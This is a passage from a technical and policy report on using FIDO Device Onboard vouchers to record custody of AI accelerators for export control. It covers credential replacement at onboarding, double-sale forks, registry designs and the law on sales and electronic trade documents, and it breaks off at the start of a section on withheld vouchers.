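A counterfeit could also pass for the genuine accelerator if it had a stolen copy of the device key. The FIDO Alliance's *FDO security requirements* (2022) lists the device key among the primary assets to protect. A registry might notice the copy if devices in two places answered challenges with the same key. The certificate authority could then revoke the device certificate, but the genuine accelerator would need a new key.

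### Revoking an entry

FDO provides for revoking device and delegate certificates, but the FIDO Alliance's rules for creating, extending and verifying vouchers include no way to revoke an entry. An entry usually contains a bare public key, which no authority issued or can withdraw. If a thief signs an entry with S's key, the accelerator will accept it for as long as the accelerator keeps the same root.

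Entries that contain certificates could partly solve this problem. A recipient may insist on checking the certificates against authorities it trusts, and could reject an entry if the authority had revoked its certificate. But the companies would first have to agree on those authorities, and the Alliance also allows a recipient to trust a certificate just because the previous owner signed it into the voucher.

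Revocation would also need reliable dates. Suppose a thief steals S's key in March and S discovers the theft in June. Entries have no dates, so revoking the key would cast doubt on every sale S had signed with it, and the thief could pass off a new entry as an old one. A registry could solve this by recording when it receives each entry. It could still accept entries filed before March, investigate those filed between March and June, and reject any filed later.

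The accelerator would not consult the registry, so it would still accept the thief's voucher. The rightful owner could prevent this by onboarding the accelerator first, which would replace the root and make the old vouchers useless. Otherwise, someone would have to reset the accelerator using factory procedures.

*Secure Ownership Management and Transfer of Consumer Internet of Things Devices* (2024) proposes a scheme in which an owner must ask the manufacturer to transfer a device. The manufacturer revokes the seller's credential as part of the transfer, so the seller can no longer prove ownership. This addresses the problem but involves the manufacturer in every resale, which FDO was designed to avoid. In a custody scheme, the registry could take on the manufacturer's role.

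### A device set up again under another root

Someone with physical access to an accelerator might be able to repeat the factory set-up, unless the hardware prevents it. The accelerator would then have a new GUID, a new HMAC secret and the hash of a different root key. Its new voucher would have no entries, so the earlier sales would be missing.

A successful onboarding would not expose this, because the accelerator's credentials would match the new voucher even though M never signed anything in it. The original voucher would now fail, and the Alliance intends the HMAC to detect this kind of reprogramming. But the HMAC helps only if someone still has the original voucher and tries to use it.

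A buyer could detect the change by comparing the root with M's published keys. A registry could detect it by looking up the device key, which would probably be unchanged and would lead to the accelerator's earlier record. If the device key had changed too, the accelerator should have no certificate from M's usual authority for the new key.

The Alliance allows a reset when a device has lost its credentials or its voucher no longer works, so a reset alone does not prove wrongdoing. A custody scheme could allow only makers and approved repairers to perform resets and require them to file a signed statement linking the old voucher to the new one. An accelerator with a new root and no such statement would need an explanation.

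### A shell company with a valid voucher

A smuggler can avoid forgery by setting up a company, generating a key pair and buying the accelerators openly. R signs them over to the company's key, and each voucher passes every check because all its signatures are genuine. Prosecutors allege that the Southeast Asian company in the Super Micro case played a similar role.

To expose a shell company, a regulator would need evidence about the business, such as who owns it, who pays its bills, and whether it has a building with enough power for the servers it orders. The regulator should check this before registering the company's key. If it discovers the deception later, it can suspend the key and refuse any new entry the company signs. It would still have to find the accelerators already delivered, but the voucher would show which seller to question first.

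### A genuine voucher without the hardware

An inspector might also find a valid voucher with an empty chassis or a cheaper server. The FIDO Device Onboard project warns that automatic onboarding makes it easier for a network to accept a substituted device, and it advises companies to check for opened boxes and broken seals. These checks help, but a smuggler can put a new seal on a box.

A better test is to disconnect the machine from outside networks and have it sign a fresh challenge with its device key. The inspector checks the device certificate in the voucher and uses the certificate's public key to verify the response. The inspector does not need the owner's private key. The FIDO Alliance suggests that a supply-chain company can keep a copy of the device certificate to authenticate the device later.

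FDO is normally dormant after onboarding, so the machine may need another way to receive the challenge. The inspector could use the existing attestation feature on Nvidia's accelerators. A custody rule should require owners to keep that feature available, since an owner could otherwise blame a missing response on a software fault.

### Signatures that have to last for years

FDO uses the same owner key to sign voucher entries and onboarding messages, and version 2.0 distinguishes the two kinds of signature with purpose tags, a technique called domain separation. Each tag is a short text label, such as `FDO-OVEntry-v1` for a voucher entry, which the owner's software adds before signing. The FIDO Alliance defines six labels. The recipient adds the label it expects before checking the signature, and the check fails if the two labels differ.

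Domain separation also lets a company restrict what its keys can do. S could set the secure hardware that holds its sales key to sign only voucher entries. An intruder could then not use the key to onboard machines, but could still sign false entries. A custody scheme that asked buyers to sign an acceptance with their owner keys would need to define its own label for acceptances.

The standard voucher signatures use RSA or elliptic curves. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could work out a private key from the matching public key, and vouchers contain many public keys. Someone with such a computer could forge an entry that appeared to date from years earlier. The Alliance highly recommends support for quantum-resistant cryptography but does not require it. In the meantime, it encourages makers to choose larger keys, because early quantum computers may break smaller ones first.

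This risk is smaller for onboarding than for custody. An onboarding signature has to stay secure only until the buyer installs the machine, perhaps for a few months, but a custody record might have to support a prosecution ten years after the sale.

A registry can protect old records without changing FDO. Hash functions should withstand quantum computers much better than these signatures do. The registry could therefore store a SHA-384 hash of each voucher when it arrives, and sign a dated list of the hashes with a quantum-resistant scheme such as ML-DSA. A voucher forged in 2036 would not match any hash on the 2026 list.

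The registry could not protect the device keys in the same way. FDO's standard device keys also use elliptic curves, so someone with a quantum computer could work out an accelerator's private key from its certificate and build a counterfeit that answered every challenge correctly. Accelerators that must prove their identity into the 2040s would need a quantum-resistant key installed at the factory, such as the ML-DSA identity in Caliptra, and a version of FDO that can use it.

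## Why the voucher starts again after installation, resale or repair

A voucher can pass every check and still cover a chip's history only up to its first installation. When operator O onboards the accelerator, O normally gives it new credentials, and the voucher that O received from reseller R stops working. O can then create a replacement voucher, which has no entries. If O later sells the accelerator, the buyer's voucher will begin with O instead of maker M.

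### How onboarding replaces the credentials

The change takes place during TO2, once the accelerator and O's server have authenticated each other and opened an encrypted channel. In the FIDO Alliance's specification, it works as follows:

1. O's server sends message 87, which contains a new GUID, new rendezvous information and a new public key called Owner2. O signs the message with the private half of Owner2.
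2. The accelerator computes an HMAC over a new voucher header that contains these values, and returns the HMAC to O.
3. O installs its software and settings.
4. The accelerator reports success in message 90 and switches to the new credentials. It now stores a hash of Owner2 where it used to store a hash of M's key.
5. O combines the new header, the new HMAC and the existing device certificate chain into a replacement voucher.

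If the connection fails before step 4, the accelerator keeps its old credentials and tries again. O should therefore keep the old voucher until the exchange is complete.

The specification is unclear about step 2 because it puts the new HMAC in three messages (86, 88 and 90). Message 86 cannot be right, since the HMAC covers the new GUID, which the accelerator does not receive until message 87. Anyone who wanted to prove the change from O's logs would have to find out which message O's software uses.

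The device certificate stays the same. When the accelerator computes the new HMAC, it includes the hash of the certificate chain from the old header. If O attached another chip's certificates to the replacement voucher, the accelerator would reject the voucher at its next onboarding.

### Two vouchers for the same accelerator

Suppose O runs the server for three years and then sells it to a new operator, P. O extends the accelerator's replacement voucher to P's key. The two vouchers look like this:

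| Field | Voucher O received from R | Voucher P receives from O |
|---|---|---|
| GUID | Set at the factory | New, set by O |
| Rendezvous information | Set at the factory | New, set by O |
| Device information | Text describing the model | The same text |
| Root key | M's key | Owner2, which belongs to O |
| HMAC | Computed at the factory | Computed when O onboarded the accelerator |
| Device certificate chain | Issued for the accelerator's device key | The same chain |
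| First entry | M signs S's key | O signs P's key |
| Second entry | S signs R's key | None |
| Third entry | R signs O's key | None |

P's voucher contains no entry or key from M, server builder S or R. Its certificates may identify M as the chip's maker, but P cannot tell from the voucher whether O bought the accelerator new or was its fifth owner. P's installation will replace the root again, and the next buyer's voucher will not mention O.

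FDO inherited this behaviour from Intel's Secure Device Onboard, which replaced a device's keys and identifiers so that no record of its earlier owners would remain. O could have used its existing owner key as the new root, but that key is also in the last entry of the old voucher, so anyone with both vouchers could have matched them. The FIDO Alliance uses a separate Owner2 key to prevent this because it worries that an attacker who can connect a device's old and new locations may learn what the device does and where it is vulnerable. However, anyone with both vouchers can still match them by the device certificate.

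New credentials also protect O from everyone who held the accelerator earlier. A custody scheme should keep that protection and restore only the connection between the vouchers.

### How O sells the accelerator to P

The FIDO Alliance describes resale in six steps but leaves most of the details to the companies:

1. O gets a public key from P, retrieves the replacement voucher and extends it to that key.
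2. O returns the device to its factory state, removing every secret except the FDO credentials from the last onboarding.
3. O re-enables FDO.
4. O switches the device off and ships it, and P installs it.
5. P loads the voucher into its onboarding service and registers with a rendezvous server.
6. The device onboards to P, which can then create another replacement voucher.

Step 2 is compulsory because the FIDO Alliance's privacy rules forbid a second transfer without a factory reset or similar action that erases user data. O would want to erase the data anyway, since the server's disks may still contain model weights or customers' files.

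Step 3 depends on the product. On some systems, O only has to change a setting. On others, onboarding removes the original FDO software, and a different copy, perhaps in the operating system, has to use the new credentials.

O may also have to update the rendezvous information, because it might point to a server on O's private network that P cannot reach. O can do this by onboarding the device to itself, which produces another replacement voucher. A registry cannot count owners by counting vouchers, because some vouchers result from maintenance.

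In Secure Device Onboard's *Resale Protocol*, the seller hands the voucher to the "Manufacturing tool", which signs it over to the next owner. The tool's name fairly describes the reselling owner's position, because in FDO a company that resells a device does the same job as the factory that built it.

### New credentials, old credentials or none

Replacing the credentials is optional. Message 87 includes a code that is 1 for new credentials, 2 to reuse the existing ones or 3 to disable FDO.

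Reuse would keep the whole history in one voucher. If O chose it at installation, the accelerator would keep its GUID, HMAC secret and hash of M's key. If O later sold the accelerator to P, O could add a fourth entry to the original voucher, which would then list M, S, R, O and P in order. The accelerator could still verify the HMAC, so an auditor could check the full chain against the hardware years after the first sale. The *go fdo* library offers reuse as a command-line option.

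However, the earlier keys would keep working too. The accelerator would still accept a voucher that ended with R's key, so R could take control if it got the accelerator to connect to R's server. M and S could do the same, and so could O after selling to P. Secure Device Onboard's *Credential Reuse Protocol* warns that reuse can give the previous owner unlimited access, and recommends against it in the normal supply chain. The FIDO Alliance also calls reuse a possible security issue when the participants belong to different organisations.

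The FIDO Alliance intends credential reuse for demonstrations and tests, and for recovery by a trusted supplier that can regain control of a device for its owner. A device may refuse reuse, and its maker can block it permanently with a write-once flag. Even if O agreed to reuse, P could choose new credentials at the next installation and end the chain. A regulator should not ask operators to accept this much risk for a record that any one of them can end.

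An owner that disables FDO has no voucher for the next sale. It might do this because it sees FDO as a way for attackers to steal control of the device, or because it never expects to resell the device. A device can also decline further transfers by returning an empty value instead of an HMAC.

O can still sell the accelerator to P after disabling FDO, because P's staff can configure it manually. Disabling FDO may not be permanent either, since the Alliance notes that someone could later load new FDO credentials by other means. An inspector should therefore not assume that an accelerator with FDO disabled has left the market.

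For most accelerators, then, new credentials are the sensible choice, and the custody scheme has to join the vouchers afterwards.

### Joining successive vouchers

FDO has no procedure for joining an old voucher to its replacement, so a regulator or the industry would have to add one. O is the best company to create the link because it normally has both keys involved: the owner key at the end of the old voucher and the Owner2 key at the start of the new one. O could do this when it installs the accelerator:

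1. O files a complete copy of the old voucher with the registry.
2. O onboards the accelerator and creates the replacement voucher.
3. O writes a short link statement and signs it with both keys.
4. The registry checks the signatures and confirms that both vouchers contain the same device public key.
5. When O sells the accelerator, it puts a hash of the link statement in the extra field of P's entry, so that P knows where the earlier history is.

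In the notation used for voucher entries, the statement would be:

```
link = Sign_O and Sign_Owner2 [ H(old voucher),
                                H(new header ‖ new HMAC),
                                H(device public key),
                                date, reason ]
```

The old owner key's signature would prevent a thief who had reset the accelerator from claiming to continue O's history. Owner2's signature would prevent O from attaching the accelerator's history to a voucher that another company controlled. The reason field would distinguish an installation from a reset, a repair or a change of rendezvous server.

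The signatures do not show that the accelerator was present. To show this, O could keep the accelerator's signed reply from onboarding, which includes a random number that O's server chose. If O's server used a number that the registry had just issued, the reply would show that the accelerator was responding to O's server at about that time. Using the onboarding reply would also avoid a conflict with the FIDO Alliance's privacy rules, which forbid a device from using its FDO keys for other purposes after the transfer. The accelerator's separate attestation key would be better for later checks.

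Step 1 conflicts with the FIDO Alliance's (2023) advice that companies should destroy all available copies of a voucher once the device has new credentials. The advice appears in a review draft about storing FDO credentials in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a common type of security chip. An archived copy would not let anyone take over the accelerator, but the registry should still restrict access to it for commercial privacy.

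The links would need little storage, roughly 450 bytes each with the key sizes in the earlier sample. A million accelerators, each with three transfers before installation and one resale afterwards, would need about 4 gigabytes for both vouchers and the link, compared with 2.5 gigabytes for the same four transfers in a single voucher.

Delegation complicates the signing. If O's Malaysian site onboards the accelerator as a delegate, the site has the Owner2 key but the purchasing office has the owner key. Either both would have to sign, or the site could sign alone and attach its delegate certificate. The registry would have to decide whether a certificate that permits onboarding also permits the site to sign custody statements.

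The old manufacturer could provide the link instead. *Secure Ownership Management and Transfer of Consumer Internet of Things Devices* describes a scheme in which the manufacturer checks the seller's identity and ownership claim before each transfer. M could do the same for O, but only if M still existed and was willing to take part in a sale that earned it nothing.

If nobody signs a link between the old voucher and P's new one, P's voucher is still valid and the accelerator still accepts it, so P may never notice that the earlier history is missing. The registry would have one record that ends with O and a new voucher that starts with an unfamiliar key. It could match them by their device certificates, but the match would not show whether O had sold the accelerator or a thief had reset it.

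The registry should therefore reject a replacement voucher without a link, and P should hold back payment until the registry accepts it. The rule should also set a deadline soon after installation, when O still has both keys and little reason to hide anything. Three years later, O may have lost one of the keys or deliberately destroyed it. For Secure Device Onboard, Intel told owners who did not plan to resell to delete the HMAC and make sure nobody could ever obtain the Owner2 private key. If O no longer had one of the keys, it would have to sign with another registered company key, and an inspector should check the accelerator in person.

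### Repairs, refurbishment and scrap

Repairs can change the hardware that a record describes even when the owner stays the same. Suppose the example server has one voucher and a signed list of its eight accelerators, and the registry also has a record for each accelerator under that accelerator's own factory key.

| Event | Server's record | Accelerators' records | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator replaced | Same voucher, new list | The failed one moves to the repairer, and its replacement moves to O | O and the repairer |
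| Mainboard replaced | New device key and voucher, linked to the old ones | Same holder, new server key | O and the repairer |
| Server refurbished | New voucher rooted in the refurbisher's key | Holder changes to the refurbisher, then to the buyer | O, the refurbisher and the buyer |
| Server scrapped | Closed | The recycler closes each one separately | O and the recycler |

**Replacing an accelerator** leaves the server's voucher valid but makes its signed list of accelerators out of date. O should challenge all eight accelerators after the repair and sign a new list. The repairer should confirm that it has received the failed accelerator, identifying it by its key if it still responds and by its serial number if not. This would prevent O from passing off a sale as a repair. If each accelerator also had its own FDO voucher, the replacement would arrive with one from the chipmaker.

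Replacing a mainboard is more disruptive if the device key was on it, because the new board then needs its own device key, credentials and voucher. A technician cannot copy the old key to the new board, because a TPM does not let anyone read it. The technician also cannot just add the new board's certificate to the old voucher, because the voucher's HMAC covers the original certificate.

A maker could avoid this by keeping a backup copy of every device key, and the FIDO Alliance acknowledges that some situations require one. But FDO's trust in a device depends on its key having no other copy. The Alliance says most applications can now transfer trust from the original key to another one, which makes backups less common. A link statement listing both the old and new device keys could transfer trust here. The accelerators would provide good supporting evidence, because the same eight would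 respond through the new board.

The failed board still contains the old key. If someone repaired it and installed it in an empty chassis, the resulting machine could pass an inspector's check as the original server. The registry should mark that key as retired, and the repairer should report whether it destroyed or reused the board.

**A refurbished server** may need only the ordinary resale procedure. But if the refurbisher resets it to a factory state with new FDO credentials, all its outstanding vouchers become invalid. The TPM draft allows someone to reset the other credentials while preserving the device key, and a custody rule should require refurbishers to preserve that key where possible. Without the same key, the refurbisher's new voucher would look much like one for a new server. O would sign the old voucher over to the refurbisher, which would then sign the link between the old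 voucher and the new one. Refurbishers often combine parts from several machines, so the new voucher would also need a new list of accelerators.

**A scrapped server** has no special status in FDO. The closest option is a code that disables the server, but O can send it only during onboarding, and it leaves the accelerators usable. The registry would need a final entry signed by O and by a recycler that had identified and destroyed each accelerator. The registry could also ask the certificate authorities to revoke the device certificates.

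A smuggler could bribe a recycler to sign for chips it never destroyed. Inspectors would have to visit recyclers without notice and compare the remains with the registry's entries. If a chip listed as destroyed later answered a challenge, inspectors would know which two companies to question.

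## When the same chip is sold to two buyers

A replacement voucher leaves out the sales that came before it. A dishonest reseller can corrupt the record earlier, while the hardware is still in its box, by signing the same voucher over to two buyers. This creates a fork, in which two valid vouchers for one device name different current owners. This is an inference from the FIDO Alliance's rules for extending and checking vouchers, not a report of an actual fraud.

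### Two valid entries from one seller

Suppose server builder S makes a server with eight accelerators, creates one voucher for it, and sells it to reseller R. The voucher has one entry, which contains R's key. R can then sign two versions of the next entry, one for buyer A and one for buyer B:

```
entry 0  = Sign_S [ H(header ‖ HMAC), H(GUID ‖ device info), extra, key_R ]

entry 1a = Sign_R [ H(entry 0), H(GUID ‖ device info), extra, key_A ]
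entry 1b = Sign_R [ H(entry 0), H(GUID ‖ device info), extra, key_B ]
```

A receives entries 0 and 1a, and B receives entries 0 and 1b. Both vouchers pass every check on the file. The hashes match, R's signature is genuine, and each buyer has the private key that matches the last public key in its own copy.

The hashes cannot reveal the fork because they refer only to earlier parts of the voucher. Entry 1a commits R to everything that came before it, but nothing in entry 0 shows how many successors R has signed. R signs each entry alone, so no other company has a chance to object.

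The server cannot detect the fork either, even when it is switched on. Its HMAC does not cover the entries, and the server does not store the number of entries. The owner's service supplies that number during onboarding, so the server would accept either buyer's voucher.

S could also start a fork. It may have kept a copy of the voucher from before it signed entry 0, and if not, it can recreate one by deleting entry 0 and everything after it. It could then sign the server over to a third buyer. If ten companies each signed one entry in a voucher, any of them could sell the device twice, and the latest buyer has to trust them all until it onboards the device.

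Someone with two vouchers for the same GUID can work out how they are related by comparing their entries in order:

- If the newer voucher contains all of the older one plus further entries, it records an ordinary sale.
- If the newer voucher is the older one with its last entries missing, someone has truncated it.
- If the vouchers agree up to a certain entry and then differ, there is a fork. The last key they have in common belongs to the company that signed twice, unless someone stole that key.

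In the example, the last shared key is R's. But A and B each have only one of the files, so neither can compare them.

### Returns can look like fraud

Removing entries is sometimes legitimate. If A wants to return a server to R for a refund, the FIDO Alliance allows A to extend the voucher "backwards" by signing an entry that contains R's key. R can then make the voucher usable again by truncating it to the first entry that contains R's key, by onboarding the server to itself and re-enabling FDO, or by resetting the server with factory procedures.

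Truncation is the easiest option because the server can stay in its box, but it is the worst for a custody trail. It deletes A's signature, the only evidence in the voucher that A gave the server back. If R then sells the server to B, an auditor who finds both buyers' vouchers can't tell from those vouchers alone whether this was a legitimate resale or a double sale.

Truncation also leaves A with a working voucher. Although A has been refunded, it could still take control of the server if the server contacted A's onboarding service before B's. If R instead onboards the server to itself, the new credentials make A's voucher useless. R would have to unpack the server and switch it on, which seems reasonable for equipment this expensive.

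A custody scheme could forbid truncation and require R to sign the next sale after A's return entry. The voucher would then show the server going from S to R, to A, back to R and then to B. Each return would add two entries towards the recommended limit of ten. A's old voucher would keep working until someone onboarded the server.

R might also fork a voucher by mistake. If R signs a server over to the wrong key and nobody with the matching private key will cooperate, R has to truncate the voucher or reset the server. A registry should accept either only with a signed explanation, and should ask the company that holds the wrong key, if there is one, to confirm the explanation.

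### Sixty-four servers and two payments

Suppose R has 64 of these servers, with 512 accelerators between them. At $280,000 per server, roughly the price in the Earthmade case, they cost about $17.9 million. A and B don't know of each other. R sells all 64 servers to A, then sells the same servers to B, and collects about $35.8 million.

| Date in 2027 | What happens | What A can see | What B can see |
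|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | A pays R. R signs 64 vouchers over to A and promises delivery on 22 March. | 64 valid vouchers | Nothing |
| 3 March | B pays R. R signs a second set of 64 vouchers over to B. | Nothing new | 64 valid vouchers |
| 5 March, 9:00 | A registers its network address with a public rendezvous server, which keeps it for 24 hours. A's software renews it every morning. | A successful registration | Nothing new |
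| 10 March, 15:00 | The servers reach B's data centre. B registers its own address, which replaces A's. | Nothing new | 64 servers and a successful registration |
| 11 March, 8:00 | B switches on 40 servers, which onboard to B. | Nothing new | 40 working servers |
| 11 March, 9:00 | A's software renews its registration, which replaces B's address. | A routine renewal | Nothing new |
| 11 March, 10:00 | B switches on the other 24 servers, which onboard to A. | 24 servers online 11 days early | 24 servers that never contact its onboarding service |
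| 22 March | R fails to deliver to A. | No servers | Nothing new |

The first buyer to complete onboarding normally gains control of a server, and the other buyer's voucher stops working. Here the outcome depends on which buyer's address the rendezvous server held when each machine contacted it. B controls 40 servers. A controls 24, containing 192 accelerators, in a building A has never visited. B can unplug those 24 servers but cannot onboard them, because A has replaced their credentials.

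A could also create replacement vouchers for the 24 servers and sign them over to another buyer. Onboarding therefore shows who controls a machine's software, not who has the machine. A registry that treated onboarding as proof of delivery would list the wrong company as the holder.

Both buyers first have reason to be suspicious on 11 March, eight days after R received the second payment. B might at first suspect a network fault. If B had switched on all 64 servers at 8:00, A would have noticed nothing until 22 March, three weeks after it paid.

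B could have used its possession of the servers to give them its address before they received A's. Under the FIDO Alliance's recommended settings, a device tries a rendezvous server on the local network before any public one. If B had run a local rendezvous server, all 64 servers would probably have onboarded to B. Once a server had received A's address, however, B could not have simply redirected the connection to its own service, because the device checks that the address and the onboarding message both lead back to the same owner key.

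Some FDO options would change the result:

- **Credential reuse.** If the first buyer to onboard a server chose to keep its existing credentials, both vouchers would continue to work and the other buyer could take over later.
- **Delegation.** A rendezvous server can store addresses for several delegates of one owner. The Alliance's rules do not clearly rule out delegates of rival owners, so a server might receive both A's and B's addresses and try them in order of priority.
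- **Rendezvous bypass.** The maker can give a device a fixed address for its owner, so that it never asks a rendezvous server. Whoever ran a service at that address on B's network would have the first chance to onboard it.

### Why the rendezvous server cannot settle the dispute

By 10 March the rendezvous server has received both sets of vouchers. If it kept the first set, it could compare the two and identify R as the company that signed twice. But the FIDO Alliance tells the server to replace the old address with the new one, and does not trust it to authorise transfers of ownership.

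Voucher entries have no dates, so the rendezvous server cannot determine which sale came first. A registered before B only because A prepared early. B's voucher might also be the innocent result of a return.

The rendezvous server may not detect the conflict. If A had waited until 20 March to register, B's address might already have expired. A and B might also have used different rendezvous servers.

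The rendezvous server could still alert the earlier registrant when a new voucher is not an extension of the one already registered. A would then have heard about the problem on 10 March, before B switched anything on. The Alliance would have to add this feature, because the reply to a registration currently contains only how many seconds the server will keep the address. A cannot look up the replacement address either, since the server gives addresses only to a device that proves its identity.

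Even this warning would come a week after both buyers had paid. To protect the buyers' money, someone has to check for a conflict when R signs the entry.

### Four ways to keep one current holder

A shared record can prevent two competing transfers by allowing each voucher entry only one registered successor. Once R files entry 1a, the record rejects entry 1b because entry 0 already has a successor. Digital cash needs a similar rule to stop someone spending the same coin twice.

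The rule works only if A and B each check, before paying, that the record has accepted their entry, because R can still sign entry 1b and a server will still accept it. If A doesn't check, R could take A's money and register only B's entry. The record must also cover truncated and replacement vouchers, which it can do by indexing everything under the permanent device key.

**The maker could run the registry.** The IETF's *Bootstrapping Remote Secure Key Infrastructure (BRSKI)*, published as RFC 8995 in 2021, provides a technical precedent, although it uses the IETF's kind of voucher, not FDO's. When a company installs a new device, a server on its network called the registrar requests a voucher from the manufacturer's service. The manufacturer records each voucher it issues in an audit log for that device. The registrar can request the log and verify it.

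The log identifies each network by a code instead of a company name. In an earlier draft, Pritikin defined this code as a hash based on the registrar's certificate. The manufacturer and the registrar both calculate the hash, so B could recognise its own code in the log and notice an unfamiliar one without learning that it belonged to A.

BRSKI could reveal a double sale or prevent one, depending on how the manufacturer used it. In its default modes, the initial owner receives control of the device, and a later claimant could discover this from the log. In its strongest modes, the manufacturer uses information from the sales channel to identify the owner in advance, so it could refuse the wrong buyer. In the example, S could do this only if it knew that R had sold the servers to A.

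This arrangement gives the manufacturer a lot of power. The IETF acknowledges that BRSKI requires significant communication between manufacturer and owner, and that resale depends on the manufacturer's willingness to authorise it. A chipmaker might prefer selling new chips to helping its customers sell old ones. It would also learn who its resellers' customers were.

**A government could run the registry.** It could apply the one-successor rule to every maker's chips and require companies to register. An export regulator needs the names of buyers and their parent companies anyway, so the registry would give it less new information than it would give a chipmaker. Foreign buyers might object to giving another government this information, and a leak would expose the whole industry's supply chains.

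Several governments might also set up separate registries. R could then register A as the chip's holder in one country and B in another, and each registry would list only one holder for the chip. To prevent this, governments would have to agree on which registry was responsible for each device and record any move between registries.

**A transparency log could make the evidence public.** A transparency log is an append-only record that outsiders can audit to see whether past entries have been changed. The IETF's working group on Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT) has designed an architecture for such logs. A company signs a statement about a product and submits it to a transparency service. The service checks the statement against its registration policy, adds it to the log, and returns a signed receipt that anyone can verify offline.

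R could submit each voucher entry as part of a SCITT statement. The SCITT service would usually store its log entries in a Merkle tree, in which each hash summarises the two below it until a single hash covers the entire log. To prove that one entry is in a log of four million, the service needs to supply only about 22 hashes, or roughly a kilobyte with SHA-384.

But a receipt for entry 1b would not prove that entry 1a was absent. Suppose R submitted A's entry at 10:00 and B's at 10:05, and the log published new entries every hour. Both buyers could have genuine receipts and pay at 10:30, before the 11:00 publication revealed the conflict. A SCITT service could prevent this with a registration policy that rejected a second successor, but it would then be acting as a registry.

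**Chipmakers, distributors and regulators could divide the operator's job by running a shared ledger.** Each would keep a copy and vote on which entry came first. Common voting methods need at least 3*f* + 1 operators to tolerate *f* dishonest ones, so seven operators could tolerate two. The ledger would prevent a second registration as long as enough operators were honest and online. But companies would reveal information about their sales to competitors, even if they encrypted the names.

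| Design | Who must be online for a sale | Who learns trade secrets | What a dishonest operator could do | Effect on a double sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker-run registry | Seller and maker | The maker | Block resales, favour a customer or change the history | Prevents a second registration |
| Government registry | Seller and registry | The government | Freeze a company's chips, leak data or change the history | Prevents a second registration |
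| Transparency log | Seller and log | The operator; the public may see timing and volume | Delay entries or show different logs to different people | Reveals it, if someone is watching |
| Shared ledger | Seller and enough operators to vote | Potentially every operator | Little alone; a large enough group could block or reverse entries | Prevents a second registration |

Every design would take away some of FDO's convenience, since R can currently sign an entry without contacting anyone.

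The best choice for export controls is probably a registry run by a government, or by an independent body that it supervises, with a transparency log underneath. The registry would reject the second sale, and the log would make it hard for the registry to change past records. Independent witnesses should sign the log's top-level hash at regular intervals, so that the operator could not show A one version and B another. The log should contain only hashes mixed with random values, and the registry should add them in fixed-size batches. Otherwise, a competitor could guess the size of a sale from the appearance of 64 new entries.

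A shared ledger would make more sense if rival governments wanted a common record and neither would let the other run it. Within one country, it would mostly add expense.

In the 64-server example, R would have registered A's entries on 1 March. When R tried to register B's on 3 March, the registry would have rejected them, and B could have kept its $17.9 million.

### Who owns the servers in law

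Without a registry, A and B would probably end up in court. Neither FDO nor the order of onboarding determines legal ownership. In the United States, the court would mainly apply Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model law on sales that every state except Louisiana has adopted in some form.

A seller can generally transfer only the rights it has. If R had delivered the servers to A and then signed vouchers over to B, B would normally have had a claim against R for its money but no claim to the servers. Section 2-403 of the UCC makes two important exceptions.

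The first protects a **good-faith purchaser** who buys from a seller with voidable title, meaning title that an earlier owner could cancel. Suppose R had paid S with a cheque that bounced. S could have reclaimed the servers from R, but not from a buyer who had since paid R for them in good faith. A thief has no title to pass on, so even an honest buyer normally gets none.

The second concerns **entrustment**. An owner who leaves goods with a merchant that deals in goods of that kind gives the merchant the power to transfer the owner's rights to a "buyer in ordinary course of business". Such a buyer buys in good faith, without knowing that the sale violates someone else's rights. Entrustment includes letting a seller keep goods after the sale.

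A paid on 1 March and left the servers with R, a server dealer. B bought them two days later without knowing about A, and took delivery. B therefore probably owns all 64 servers, including the 24 that A controls. The result would probably be the same if A had not yet become the owner, since title often passes only on shipment or delivery under the UCC. A could claim a refund and damages from R, but R might not be able to pay.

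Similar rules apply along some of the alleged smuggling routes. Section 24 of the UK's Sale of Goods Act 1979, which also applies in Singapore, protects a second buyer who receives the goods in good faith and without notice of the earlier sale.

A registry could change the outcome. If B checked it and saw that A was the registered holder, B could hardly claim not to have known. The outcome is less certain if B did not check. The test for a buyer in ordinary course depends on actual knowledge, but the UCC's definition of good faith also includes reasonable commercial standards of fair dealing. If checking the registry were normal practice in the chip trade, a court might hold the failure to check against B.

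Legislators could remove the doubt by giving registration legal effect, as the United States does for aircraft. Until someone files an aircraft transfer with the federal registry, it is generally not valid against outsiders who have no actual notice of it. Under a similar law for accelerators, A could have protected itself by registering on 1 March, even though R still had the servers.

### Would a voucher count as a trade document?

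A could also have protected itself with a document that stood for the goods. A bill of lading, for example, is a carrier's receipt whose holder can demand the cargo. Paper suits this purpose because only one person can hold an original at a time. Anyone can copy an electronic file, so laws on electronic trade documents require a system that gives one person exclusive control.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Electronic Transferable Records in 2017, and Singapore enacted a version in 2021. Under Article 11, a reliable method must establish one person's exclusive control of the record and identify that person as the one in control. A public key might be enough to identify the person, since the Model Law allows bearer records, which do not name the holder. But a voucher does not establish exclusive control, because R can sign it over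 to both A and B.

The UK's Electronic Trade Documents Act 2023 requires a reliable system that does five things:

| Requirement of the UK Act | Does a bare voucher meet it? |
|---|---|
| Distinguish the document from copies | No. Every copy of the file is identical, and none is the original. |
| Protect it against unauthorised alteration | Partly. Signatures reveal changed entries but not missing ones at the end. |
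| Prevent more than one person from controlling it at once | No. A and B can both use their versions. |
| Let the person in control demonstrate that control | Yes. A can sign a random number with its owner key. |
| Deprive the previous holder of control on transfer | No. R keeps its private key and the version that ends with its own public key. |

The one-successor rule could meet the requirements that a voucher alone does not meet. The trade document would then be the registry's current entry instead of the file that R emailed to A. Once R had transferred the entry to A, R could not also transfer it to B.

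The voucher would still fail a more basic requirement of both laws, that the document entitle its holder to claim performance of an obligation, such as a carrier's promise to deliver cargo. A voucher lets its owner onboard a device, but it contains no promise to hand over the hardware.

Buyers could solve this without waiting for a new law on vouchers. R could put the 64 servers in an independent warehouse, which would issue an electronic receipt listing their device keys. Article 7 of the UCC already recognises electronic warehouse receipts, and the UK Act covers them too. A would pay only when it received both the vouchers and control of the receipt, and the warehouse would release the servers only to whoever controlled the receipt. R could still sign a second set of vouchers for B, but it could not deliver the servers.

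## Withheld, lost and unreported vouchers

A registry can reject a second sale of the same chip only if sellers file their entries. An entry may be missing because the seller is withholding the voucher from the buyer, the owner has lost the voucher or its key, or both parties have agreed not to report the sale. Buyers who need a voucher will complain, and owners who have lost one will try to replace it, so recovery procedures can help them, but those procedures do nothing about a sale that both companies want to hide.

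### When the seller keeps the voucher

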